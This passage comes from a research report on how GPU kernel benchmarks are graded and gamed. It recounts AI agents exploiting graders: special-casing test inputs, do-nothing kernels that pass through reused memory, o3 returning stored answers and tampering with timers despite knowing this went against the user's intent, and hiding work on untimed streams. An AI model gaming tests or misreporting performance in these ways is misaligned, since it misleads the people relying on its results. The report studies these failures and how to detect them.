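Their solution is to measure the error relative to the size of the whole output, to check how much of the output the kernel has written, and to test known properties, such as rows that add up to 1. HPCAgent-Bench also limits the relative error of the whole output, but allows more error for long sums. Lin and colleagues set a separate tolerance for each workload by running the reference repeatedly and adding a margin. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) is looser, requiring only a set share of the values to be within the limits. This accommodates low-precision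 arithmetic, but a kernel that is badly wrong in a few places could pass.

### Which inputs should the grader use?

On some tasks, no choice of test inputs can distinguish a real computation from a shortcut. METR's quality filters removed 43 KernelBench tasks, some because their outputs barely changed with the input, and the Stanford lab repaired many of these. *KernelBench-Verified* found three Level 2 tasks whose output is always zero. One of them reduces each row to its largest number and then subtracts the average of what remains. Only that number remains, so the result is zero. GPT-5.5 detected this on all three tasks, returned zeros and had speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. Its answers were mathematically right, but they don't measure its skill at writing kernels, and *KernelBench-Verified* excludes the tasks.

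On most tasks, more varied inputs help. *KernelBench v0.1* added a function that draws numbers from several distributions, including some with extreme values and some with only positive ones, although the normal distribution remains the default. *KernelBench-Verified* tests each kernel on the usual random numbers between 0 and 1, then on the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel has to pass all four tests, and the model isn't shown the last three.

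The negative inputs exposed the most failures. One task applies ReLU, which changes only negative numbers, and GPT-5.5's prompt showed that the test inputs contained none. Its program returned the input unchanged if it had the exact shape used in the test, and ran a proper ReLU kernel otherwise. The program passed the standard test with a speedup of 374, the highest in the evaluation, but failed on negative inputs.

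Testing on larger inputs exposed an honest mistake in another GPT-5.5 kernel, which computed a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This formula needs only one pass over the data, but it can lose most of the accurate digits when the two numbers are nearly equal. The error was below 0.0001 on the usual inputs but 0.236 on inputs three times as large, which a training run could easily produce.

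Benchmarks differ in whether they vary the shapes as well. SOL-ExecBench typically tests each kernel on about 16 combinations of sizes, such as batches of 1 to 64 and sequences of 128 to 8,192 tokens. HPCAgent-Bench draws the sizes at random and keeps them secret. *KernelBench-Verified* leaves the shapes fixed because tailoring a kernel to one shape is normal engineering. One GPT-5.5 kernel had a speedup of 2.2 partly because it assumed exactly 64 channels, which let the compiler keep all intermediate values in registers. Varying only the shapes would also have missed the ReLU shortcut, because that program behaved correctly for every shape except the one in the test.

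A kernel for training also needs its backward pass checked. The grader gives the kernel and the reference the same gradients from the later layers, then compares the gradients they pass back. Of the 235 tasks in SOL-ExecBench, 46 are backward passes, while *KernelBench-Verified* covers only inference. Mistakes in training code are easy to miss because they rarely cause a crash. *rl-triton*, a set of kernels for reinforcement learning, describes a possible error that would count the estimated value of the final state twice at every step. The results would still look plausible, so *rl-triton* checks every kernel against a separate, step-by-step reference before timing it.

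### Why passing the tests is not proof

A test covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and an incorrect kernel may give correct outputs for all of them. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports of false speedups of up to 50x from incorrect kernels that had passed testing.

Some wrong kernels passed even the four tests of *KernelBench-Verified*. One task multiplies each column of a large table by its own label, 1 or −1, and eventually averages the results over about a billion entries. Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that used the row's label instead of the column's. With random numbers and random labels, both versions give almost the same average, so the kernel passed with a speedup of 8.3. On real data, where the labels mean something, the results could be very different.

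To find out how many such cases remained, *KernelBench-Verified* had two language models review the code of all 453 kernels that had passed every test and were faster than PyTorch. Both models objected to six, and a manual review confirmed that four were wrong. The true number may be higher, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone objected to eight more, which the paper describes as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance. The benchmark robust-kbench also uses a language model as a reviewer. Such reviews can detect a fault that no test input triggers, but the reviewing model can be wrong.

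Timing between threads can also cause hidden errors. If one thread reads a value before another has finished writing it, the result may be right on most runs and wrong on a few, so repeated testing cannot prove that a kernel is free of such errors. Sul and Ré sped up a matrix kernel by removing two instructions that made the GPU wait for its data. To be sure this was safe, they worked through NVIDIA's documentation step by step and showed that the hardware already guaranteed the right order.

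### Choosing the baseline

The measured speedup of a correct, accurately timed kernel still depends on the baseline. PyTorch eager is the usual choice because it runs every task, whereas torch.compile fails on some programs. Agarwal and colleagues compare each kernel with the fastest of three baselines: eager mode, torch.compile, and previously recorded torch.compile timings. Under this stricter rule, GPT-5.6 had verified speedups on 22 of 56 single-operation tasks, with a median speedup of 1.24 among those 22.

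Lin and colleagues keep the program that defines the right answer separate from the one that sets the time to beat. The first is simple PyTorch code, written to be readable. The second is the fastest valid version that a group of agents could produce using only PyTorch and standard Python packages. SOL-ExecBench then scores a kernel by how its time, $T_k$, compares with this baseline, $T_b$, and with the speed-of-light bound, $T_{\text{SOL}}$:

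$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{SOL}})}$$

A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. If the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between agents' speedups over the simple PyTorch code and their distance from the bound. A kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware requires.

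The baseline's settings also affect the measured speedup. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices at full precision, without tensor cores. On NVIDIA GPUs since the A100, one line of code switches on TF32, a mode that rounds the inputs slightly so that tensor cores can process them. Large multiplications can then run up to eight times as fast. If the baseline leaves TF32 off, a kernel can show a large speedup just by using tensor cores, which PyTorch could have used too.

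### What changed in KernelBench-Verified

*KernelBench-Verified*, which researchers at Meta and Stanford published in July 2026, combines a TF32 baseline with the four input tests. Each of seven models wrote five kernels per task, and its fastest correct one counted. All the kernels ran on H200 GPUs. GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43 under the standard rules to 0.88 under the new ones, which means its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch. The table shows the results for all tasks under the new rules.

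| Model | Mean speedup of correct kernels | Tasks solved correctly | Tasks faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 98.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 90.7% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 89.9% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 87.9% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 94.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 96.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 93.5% | 40.9% |

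No model averaged more than 1 on any level, but GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on about half the tasks. An engineer could use those kernels and ignore the rest. Some of the gains were large and genuine. For one activation function, PyTorch launched seven kernels, and GPT-5.5 combined them into one that ran 8.5 times as fast. However, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch did, which could rule them out in a training run that already fills the GPU's memory.

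The baseline accounts for most of the fall on Level 2, where matrix multiplication and convolution dominate. Switching on TF32 in the baseline cut GPT-5.5's average there from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85. On Level 1, the hidden tests alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the TF32 baseline then lowered it to 0.90. Level 1 has many simple operations such as ReLU, which TF32 doesn't speed up and which are the easiest to fake. Across all seven models, the baseline alone made a large difference on 53 of the 250 tasks, the hidden tests alone changed a verdict on 29, and both mattered on six.

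The TF32 baseline may be unfair, because the prompt contained ordinary PyTorch code and the standard rules had compared kernels with that code at full precision. The paper acknowledges that the new baseline penalizes models that sensibly leave a multiplication to NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. In one example, GPT-5.5 did this and fused the four operations that followed, but its speedup was only 0.21. The paper attributes this to the multiplication taking up most of the time, which leaves little for fusion to save. That can't explain why the kernel was almost five times slower than the baseline. The kernel may have called the library with TF32 switched off. If so, part of the fall from 1.43 to 0.88 reflects a missing setting rather than a lack of skill at writing kernels.

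A second experiment, which repeated the evaluation in BF16, supports this reading. PyTorch uses tensor cores automatically for BF16. GPT-5.5's average on Level 2 rose to 1.63, and five of the seven models averaged above 1. Faster multiplication also makes fusion more valuable, because moving data takes a larger share of the total time. In the example with four fused operations, the speedup rose from 0.21 to 1.70. BF16 is also closer to how large models run today, but the models made more mistakes with it. GPT-5.5 solved 84.5% of the Level 2 tasks instead of 99%.

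All these results understate what agents can do, because the models wrote each kernel in a single turn and couldn't compile it, see an error or measure its speed. An agent would soon notice that its kernel took five times as long as PyTorch and could look for the cause. In the original KernelBench experiments, feedback doubled the share of Level 2 tasks on which DeepSeek R1 beat PyTorch. In HPCAgent-Bench, agents that couldn't check their score and could submit only once produced programs 0.88 times as fast as those of agents with unlimited attempts. *KernelBench-Verified* also expects feedback to improve the results, but warns that it would help models adjust their kernels to the hidden tests.

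### The speed-of-light bound as a check

The speed-of-light bound is a test that doesn't depend on the baseline or the choice of inputs. If a kernel's measured time is below the bound, the kernel has skipped some of the work, or the timer or the bound is wrong. The input to GPT-5.5's false ReLU has 1.6 billion four-byte numbers. Reading them all and writing the results moves 12.9 GB, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on an H200. A real speedup of 374 would therefore require PyTorch to take at least a second. The Stanford lab measured 7 milliseconds for its enlarged ReLU task on the older H100. Agarwal and colleagues examined the softmax kernel with a speedup of 283 because it was suspicious for the same reason.

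The bound can't detect a wrong kernel that runs at a believable speed, such as the other softmax kernel, which had a speedup of 1.74. Kimi's kernel with the mixed-up labels is even harder to detect, because it reads as much data as a correct kernel would. In that task, PyTorch eager passes over the large table about seven times and a fused kernel needs only one pass, so a correct version could have had a similar speedup.

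The check is also weakest where the baseline is slowest. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool used to compute SOL-ExecBench's bounds, compares the tool's bounds for KernelBench tasks with PyTorch eager's running times. On average, PyTorch takes 4.3 times as long as the bound on Level 1, 21.6 times on Level 2 and 54.6 times on Level 3. A false 20-fold speedup on a typical Level 3 task would therefore not exceed the physical limit.

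## What went wrong in the Sakana AI CUDA Engineer results?

In February 2025, the month KernelBench appeared, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system that it said could write CUDA kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Sakana expected such speedups to accelerate training and running large models. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes running the system on all 250 scored KernelBench tasks. Clark (2025), in issue 401 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, called the work a nice example of using AI to improve the inputs to training its successors. But within a day or so, outside users found that they couldn't reproduce the results, and that at least one of the kernels reported as fastest was slower than PyTorch.

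### How the system worked

In the first of the system's four stages, a language model rewrote each PyTorch module as a plain function that takes the network's parameters as arguments. Next, a model translated the function into CUDA, and the system compiled the result and compared its output with PyTorch's. If the kernel failed, another model summarized the error and the translator tried again. OpenAI's o1-preview translated 89 of the 100 Level 1 tasks in ten attempts with this feedback, compared with 63 in ten independent attempts without it.

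The third stage was an evolutionary search for speed. In each of ten rounds, the system generated four new kernels using a group of four language models. The prompt included up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest to indicate which changes had helped. Sometimes the system picked fast kernels that used different techniques and prompted a model to combine them. In the last stage, it stored the finished kernels in an archive and used them as examples for similar tasks. The process cost about $15 per kernel in model fees and took less than two hours.

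The search worked properly in some cases, such as ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. The translated version was 1.04 times as fast as PyTorch and still called PyTorch's own routines for the convolutions. The search then fused two small steps that follow the convolutions, an addition and a ReLU, into one kernel. This raised the speedup to 1.32, and changes to the thread layout and the use of shared memory brought it to about 1.4.

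A search like this keeps the kernels that score best, so it depends heavily on the correctness check. A broken kernel that passes the check will often be the fastest, because it skips some of the work. The system then shows that kernel to the language models as the best example so far, and they may copy the fault.

### How a kernel could pass without doing the work

Sakana had published about 30,000 of the generated kernels, including more than 17,000 that it labelled correct, so outsiders could run them. One kernel that Sakana advertised as about 150 times faster than PyTorch was actually about three times slower than PyTorch. Lange and colleagues credit a Twitter user, @main_horse, with helping to identify the cause, a flaw in how the grader handled memory.

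When a program no longer needs an array, PyTorch returns that block of GPU memory to a pool without erasing it, and often reuses the block for the next request of the same size. Suppose a grader runs the reference program, keeps a copy of the answer and releases the original. PyTorch then allocates the new kernel's output in the block that still contains the answer. If the kernel writes nothing, the grader compares the old answer with the copy and finds a match. A kernel that fills in only part of its output also passes, because the remaining values are already right.

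Running the two programs in the opposite order reveals the problem. A kernel that computes the answer passes in either order, but one that does nothing fails the comparison when it runs first, because the correct answer isn't in memory yet and the kernel returns whatever the block already contained.

This could happen without the model planning it. The model could mistakenly write a kernel that launches too few threads and leaves most of the output unwritten, and the search would then select that kernel for its speed.

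METR had published an example of the same flaw six days before the date of Sakana's report. Its staff inspected their agents' kernels by hand and removed one result that was "way too fast". They believed the kernel had received the memory used by the reference solution and so had the answer without computing it. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later listed do-nothing kernels that reuse memory among the common exploits on KernelBench.

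### Sakana's correction

By 24 February, Sakana had issued a statement apologizing for its oversight. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the website Hackster, reproduces much of the statement. Sakana said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and that it could exploit the benchmark's tasks in other ways. The company had strengthened its grader and promised to revise the paper.

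The revised report changes "a number of cases" to "a small percentage of cases", without giving a count. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said more bluntly that the system had "cheated", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarizes a report in Nikkei Asia. He said preliminary results put the real gains closer to 10% to 100%, which would mean speedups of 1.1 to 2 times.

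### The tasks were also at fault

In September 2025, the same six researchers published a second paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), and this time they looked for the cause of their high scores. They ran a newer version of the system on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2 of the original KernelBench. The average speedup was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated. By August 2026, Sakana's announcement page carried only this paper's abstract, without the original claims or the apology.

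The researchers flagged 88 of the 200 tasks. Some had outputs that were always close to zero or barely changed with the input. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled the PyTorch code in more than 70 of the 88 as inefficient or doing redundant work. The paper prints two kernels from flagged tasks, and they have very different problems.

One task runs a 3D convolution, averages the result over all channels, adds a constant, applies softmax and tanh, and multiplies by a fixed number. After the averaging, softmax is applied to a single value, so it always returns 1, whatever the convolution produced. The final output is therefore the same constant at every position. The generated kernel, which had a speedup of 124x, writes this constant directly and includes a comment explaining why. Its code still has loops for the convolution, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can delete them.

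The other kernel multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix and had a speedup of 51x. The speedup is real but comes from an inefficient reference program, as in the original KernelBench experiments on this task. The printed code is also safe only for matrices whose width is a multiple of 128 and whose height is a multiple of 8. For other sizes, it writes zeros over values in the next row or past the end of the matrix. KernelBench tests only one size, so it can't detect this error.

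If 3.13 is an arithmetic mean over the 200 tasks, these two kernels alone account for about 0.87 of it. But the lower average of 1.49 may be an underestimate, because removing the tasks that Claude flagged as inefficient discards some genuine gains along with the false ones. One of those tasks multiplies matrices, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. This is an ordinary neural-network layer, and a kernel engineer would fuse its three steps. Claude also flagged RMSNorm, a normalization step that the researchers included in their own new benchmark.

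### Separating the faults

In November 2025, Lange and colleagues still listed two of the largest speedups on their project page, one on instance normalization and one on lower triangular matrix multiplication. The table compares these two with three speedups highlighted in the revised report.

| Operation | Speedup claimed | What is now known |
|---|---|---|
| Instance normalization | 381 | about 4 in the revised report |
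| Lower triangular matrix multiplication | 147 | at best about 4.5 in the revised report |
| 3D convolution, group normalization, mean | 112 | the answer barely depends on the input |
| 3D transposed convolution, mean, softmax, tanh | 84 | the answer is a constant |
| Diagonal matrix multiplication | 57 | the PyTorch code does needless work |

The memory flaw let wrong kernels pass, and a better grader would have rejected them. The softmax kernel gives the right answer for every possible input, so no correctness test can reject it and the task itself has to change. In the diagonal task, the computation is worth doing, and the only problem is an unreasonable baseline. These are three different problems, though people often call them all cheating. A benchmark that fixed only its grader would still report speedups of 50 to 120 times.

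The researchers also showed poor judgment, which flaws in the grader and tasks don't excuse. The original text of the Hackster article reports that Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing answers from an earlier PyTorch run. The company therefore knew about this kind of exploit before publishing and should have suspected its most extreme remaining results first.

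A comparison with the speed-of-light bound would have helped expose the error. A true 381x speedup would mean that PyTorch was running instance normalization at less than 0.3% of the speed the hardware allows, which would be remarkably slow for a library routine. *SOLAR* estimates that PyTorch takes on average about four times as long as the bound on KernelBench's single operations.

The figure for triangular matrices is just as hard to believe. A lower triangular matrix has only zeros above its diagonal, and a kernel that skips them needs about a sixth of the usual arithmetic to multiply two such matrices. That could make it six times as fast as PyTorch's ordinary multiplication. Using tensor cores through TF32 might multiply that by eight, to 48. Sakana claimed three times that on its page, although its report notes that its language models struggled to use tensor cores and rarely beat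 PyTorch at matrix multiplication.

Lange and colleagues write that they checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for trivial code, but the revised report still highlights the softmax task and the 112-fold speedup in the table. The task with the 112-fold speedup normalizes values so that they average zero, apart from a fixed offset, and then takes their average, so the result depends only on the offset. The speedup over PyTorch appeared during translation, before the search for speed had begun. A gain that large at that stage should have prompted someone to recheck the task description.

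The researchers also knew that METR had removed more than 40 flawed tasks from KernelBench. They kept the full set to compare their results with the original ones. This is a fair reason to report an overall score on all 250 tasks, but it doesn't justify using the most extreme results as headlines.

### What robust-kbench tests

The September paper also introduced a new benchmark, robust-kbench. Each task comes with several sets of starting parameters and several input configurations, so a kernel that hardcodes an answer or assumes one shape should fail. The grader measures running time in more than one way. The tasks are parts of recognizable networks instead of random sequences of operations, including layers from a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, a block of ResNet-18 and components of the language model Llama. Some tasks test the backward pass, which KernelBench omits.

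The researchers added three language-model reviewers to their system to check kernels for compilation errors, illegal memory accesses and wrong results. In each round, the models propose eight kernels, and only the four that the reviewers rate highest are run on a GPU. For forward passes, this raised the share of working kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. The reviewers save GPU time but can't replace testing, because the one that checks numerical results was right 73% of the time on 30 kernels. Half of those kernels were correct, so guessing would score 50%.

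On the new tasks, Lange and colleagues report speedups of up to 2.5x over PyTorch eager for forward passes. They ran the search with one input shape per task, then timed the finished kernels on other shapes. The ResNet kernel kept its advantage, but the kernels for LayerNorm (another normalization step) and for a small layer with a ReLU lost speed. A correct kernel can therefore be tuned too closely to the shape used in the search, so a benchmark has to vary the shapes when measuring speed as well as when checking correctness.

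### What survived of the original claim

The system could write working kernels, and many of them were modestly faster than PyTorch eager. The revised February report gives a median speedup of 1.34 across all 250 tasks, with 186 kernels at least as fast as PyTorch. Because it is a median, this figure is more believable than the headline speedups, although it still includes the flawed tasks. It roughly agrees with the average of 1.49 on the filtered tasks and with Ha's estimate of 1.1 to 2. METR got a somewhat higher average of 2.0 that month on its modified version of KernelBench, by taking the best kernel from several models and counting failures as a speedup of 1.

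At $15 per kernel, a speedup of 1.3 soon pays for itself on a computation that runs for weeks. But much of the gain disappears against a stronger baseline. On the full architectures in Level 3, Sakana's kernels had a median speedup of 1.29 over PyTorch eager but only 0.92 over torch.compile, so they were typically slower than what a user would get by adding one line of code to turn on PyTorch's compiler.

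The claim about training had the least support. Every kernel in the February report covers only the forward pass, as the researchers acknowledge, so even a genuine 100-fold speedup would not have affected most of the arithmetic in a training step. When they tried backward passes for robust-kbench, the gains were smaller than for forward passes. They suggest that language models may have seen few examples of backward-pass kernels, and that combining fusion with recomputed values makes the code more complex.

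## How often do agents exploit kernel graders, and what reduces it?

Grader exploitation, also called reward hacking, means getting a high score through a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Published rates on kernel tasks range from under 1% to 84%, largely because researchers count different things. A program that tampers with the timer is a clear case. One research group also counts every kernel whose speedup disappears in a training run, even if the code is legitimate.

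### METR's observations of o3

The best-known figures come from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, and are for an early version of OpenAI's o3. On HCAST, METR's general suite of software tasks, o3 exploited the grader or tried to in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of roughly 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run. METR saw similar results with the released version of o3.

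In one of METR's examples, o3 was asked for a fast Triton kernel and wrote a program that returned the reference answer the grader had already computed. The program also interfered with the timing, so it seemed to take almost no time. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Unlike Sakana's do-nothing kernels, this program could not have been an honest mistake.

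METR suggests several reasons for the difference between the two suites. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software. It didn't test these explanations separately. Public grading code is common in kernel work, though. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) describes open kernel competitions in which several exploits got past the checks, including some with physically impossible scores.

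The true rates for o3 may be higher, because METR's methods missed cases. On RE-Bench, METR staff read the runs with suspiciously high scores, then every run of the tasks where they had found an exploit. On HCAST, a second model flagged suspicious runs for staff to read. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, it found five exploits in total, only two of which both methods caught.

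METR knows of only one case in which a person taking the same tests as the agents exploited the grader, even though it paid people more for better scores. METR also says that people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

### When speedup becomes the training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many kernels, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If a flaw in the grader produces high scores, the model learns to use the flaw. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a model this way on KernelBench. In the first implementation, 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8%) ran work on a second stream, where the timer did not measure it. The average speedup appeared to be 18x. Other kernels shrank the task or reused old results.

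Li and colleagues changed the grader to wait for every stream to finish and added further safeguards. Their published speedups average 3.12x, with a median of 1.42x. That average may still be too high, because the largest remaining speedup is 120x, on Level 2, where several tasks have constant outputs.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, give no rate for their own training runs, but they explain why weak models are especially prone to exploits. Their grader gave an incorrect kernel 0 and a correct one

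$$S = 0.3 + \text{speedup}$$

A program that just calls PyTorch runs at PyTorch's speed and scores 1.3, while a correct kernel that the model writes itself scores only 0.8 if it takes twice as long. The first model tried, a small one with 7 billion parameters, often couldn't write a correct kernel, so calling PyTorch was probably the only way it could earn a reward.

The training method made this worse because it compares each answer with the others for the same task. If one of 16 answers copies PyTorch and the other 15 fail, the copy's score is almost four standard deviations above the average, and training strongly reinforces it.

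Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, which could earn rewards honestly but still found a milder shortcut. On Level 2 tasks, it fused the operations that needed little compute and left the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch. The researchers then gave a score of 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations. This forces the model to practise writing difficult kernels, but it also forbids a sensible engineering approach that PyTorch's own compiler often uses.

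### Speedups that vanish inside a training run

The highest rates come from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from Weco AI, a company that develops such agents. The full study appears in an appendix to *SpecBench* (2026). Agents spent 100 steps improving kernels for 43 KernelBench tasks and could see only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the finished kernels into complete training workloads and measured training speed. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was faster than PyTorch in isolation but training failed or got no faster.

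By this measure, the rate was 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of tasks with a faster kernel exceeded the share with faster training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 optimization steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Most of the useful gains apparently came early, and later steps mainly improved the visible score.

These rates include more than cheating. A correct kernel can also fail the test because its operation takes up too little of a training step to matter, because it has no backward pass, or because it is fast only in isolation, like the convolution that Zeng and colleagues tested. But for anyone who reads kernel scores as evidence about training, the result is more damaging than a count of deliberate exploits, because most wins on the visible test did not make training faster.

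The newest exploit rates of this kind are lower. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite another's code and kept the rewrites that did best on hidden evaluations. They did not use kernel tasks to select rewrites. On 38 combinations of a kernel and a training workload, the exploit rate was 55% for the original agent, 32% for the final one, and 39% for Weco's human-designed agent. All three used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the differences came from the software around it.

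There were only 38 combinations, so the fall from 55% to 32% is about nine cases, and the gap between the final agent and the human-designed one is about three. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused the fall. One candidate is a standing instruction to prefer robust solutions because hidden data would decide the score. Neither Weco study tested a model released in the second half of 2026.

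### How much can exploits inflate a score?

A few exploits can greatly distort a benchmark that keeps only the fastest kernel for each task. The clearest measurement is in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, by Hari, Balaji and colleagues at NVIDIA (March 2026). Their agents had 40 attempts at each of 59 KernelBench tasks. Afterwards, the researchers applied three checks:

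- They flagged any kernel that ran more than 10% faster than the speed-of-light bound.
- A language model compared the code with the reference program and a description of the work the task requires.
- A program examined which kernels had run on the GPU, to find answers that only called PyTorch's libraries.

In one set-up, GPT-5.2 wrote its kernels in a compact language the researchers designed for agents. The checks excluded 306 attempts, about 13% of the total. Without them, the geometric mean speedup would have been 5.34x instead of 2.85x.

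Speedups can also be inflated without cheating. With the same language, GPT-5-mini's speedup would have been 2.28 instead of 1.27 if the researchers had accepted answers that only called PyTorch. Those answers work and might satisfy a user, but they don't show that the model can write a kernel.

Stronger models found more sophisticated exploits. In each set-up, the reviewing model flagged GPT-5.2 between 104 and 139 times for returning a constant or stored answer, but rarely flagged the weaker models for this. Once agents had found an exploit, they tended to keep using it in later attempts. A better model may therefore stop copying PyTorch, as happened in Baronio and colleagues' training, but still find flaws in the grader that a weaker model would miss.

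Hari and colleagues also had a language model review Sakana's published kernels. For each task, it started with the fastest kernel that Sakana had labelled correct and moved on to the next whenever it rejected one. It reviewed 450 kernels and accepted one for 52 of the 59 tasks. By Sakana's timings, the accepted kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13.

The nearly 400 rejections don't give a rate for the whole archive, because the review began with the fastest kernels, where exploits are most likely. The rejections also include kernels that only called PyTorch. But the researchers didn't run any of the code, so they could have missed faults that are hard to see by reading it.

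### When is a shortcut a cheat?

The hardest shortcut to classify is returning zeros on KernelBench tasks whose correct output is always zero. Hari and colleagues concede that this is arguably a valid optimization, but like *KernelBench-Verified*, they exclude such a task because the shortcut avoids the work they want to test. Whether it counts as cheating depends on whether the score is meant to measure the program's usefulness or the skill of the agent that wrote it.

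Whether other cases count as exploits depends on how the output is used next. Some of GPT-5.2's kernels were supposed to transpose a matrix but only relabelled its rows and columns, without moving the data. That is fine if the next operation can read the new layout, and a good engineer might do it on purpose. To be cautious, Hari and colleagues counted it as an exploit.

They were more lenient with kernels that stored and reused a copy of the network's weights. They classed this as a minor issue and accepted the kernels. The copy stays correct in the benchmark, which tests inference with fixed weights. In training, the weights change at every step, so such a kernel could keep computing with old values, which can be a serious bug.

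Reviewers often disagree about such cases. When two language models reviewed the fast kernels in *KernelBench-Verified*, at least one objected to 48 of them, but both objected to only six. The GPT reviewer alone objected to 34, mostly over how they handled rare inputs, such as values that are not valid numbers. Two of the six kernels that both reviewers objected to turned out to be legitimately tuned for a fixed shape.

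An agent's intent isn't enough to establish whether it cheated, either. METR describes runs in which an agent wrongly assumed it had access to the answers to some programming problems and tried to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking, but acknowledges that it may not be cheating when there are no answers to find.

### Which remedies work?

Telling a model not to cheat has had little effect. METR added four different instructions to one RE-Bench task and ran o3 20 times with each. Asking o3 not to cheat or to solve the task as intended made almost no difference, and most runs still began with a plan to exploit the grader. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research, 14 of 20 runs began with such a plan.

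When Hari and colleagues repeated their experiments with instructions not to rely on PyTorch alone and not to game the test, they got a mixed result with GPT-5-mini. The table shows the number of flagged attempts without and with these instructions.

| Agent | Only called PyTorch | Other exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 113 → 8 | 9 → 1 |
| With the kernel language | 345 → 51 | 50 → 95 |
| With speed-of-light guidance | 15 → 10 | 3 → 11 |
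| With both | 63 → 26 | 35 → 19 |

The agents mostly followed the specific rule against relying on PyTorch. The general warning didn't help, as the total number of other exploits rose from 97 to 126. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a November paper on kernel-writing agents, still includes such warnings but doesn't count them as enforcement, relying instead on code inspection and on isolating the kernel from the reference output.

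Asking agents to review their own work doesn't reliably reduce reward hacking either. Zhao and colleagues had agents stop at random to check their own progress for signs of it. With a 15% chance of a review after each step, the rate of reward hacking on kernel tasks fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. It didn't fall with a 10% or 20% chance, so the improvement at 15% may be luck. Reviewing every improvement in the score reduced the rate on kernel tasks to 59.1%, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

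Fixing the grader works much better against known flaws. Once a timer waits for every stream, a kernel gains nothing by moving work to a second stream, even if the model tries to cheat. Newer benchmarks include such protections from the start. *CANN Bench* (2026), for Huawei's Ascend chips, credits speed only if it detects the submitted kernel running on the chip. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests each kernel inside a real AI framework and runs the timing and accuracy checks in separate processes that the kernel can't access.

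But a repair only covers flaws someone has thought of. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that read meaningless data and still passed the company's checks with an apparent 104x speedup. Wafer caught it only after adding a check that the kernel gives the same output each time.

Hidden tests can catch exploits that nobody predicted, but only if the faulty kernel gives wrong answers on the new inputs. They don't catch a manipulated timer. The evidence for hidden tests is strong, since the later review in *KernelBench-Verified* confirmed faults in only 0.9% of the fast kernels that had passed them. The true rate could be higher, however, and the models worked without feedback.

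The speed-of-light bound can catch some of those timing exploits even when nobody knows how they work. It catches few in practice, because most of the exploits Hari and colleagues found did not produce times faster than the physical limit.

A second model can detect faults that no test triggers, but it misses many. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as a reviewer during training, and it identified just over 60% of exploits. They ran it whenever the reward jumped and showed it the three most similar cases from a growing database. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a more careful system for GSO, a benchmark of general software optimization. The system takes the majority of several independent verdicts from GPT-5, and it was tuned on hundreds of human-checked cases. It flagged 30% of the models' solutions. A majority vote reduces random errors, but it can't correct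 a mistake that the model makes every time.

Researchers still judge the other methods against review by human experts. METR's automatic filters raised so many false alarms that its staff had to read every flagged run. This review takes time and knowledge of the task, and METR expects it to become harder as models improve. Most audits therefore combine an automatic filter with human review of a small number of cases, so they miss any exploit the filter doesn't flag.

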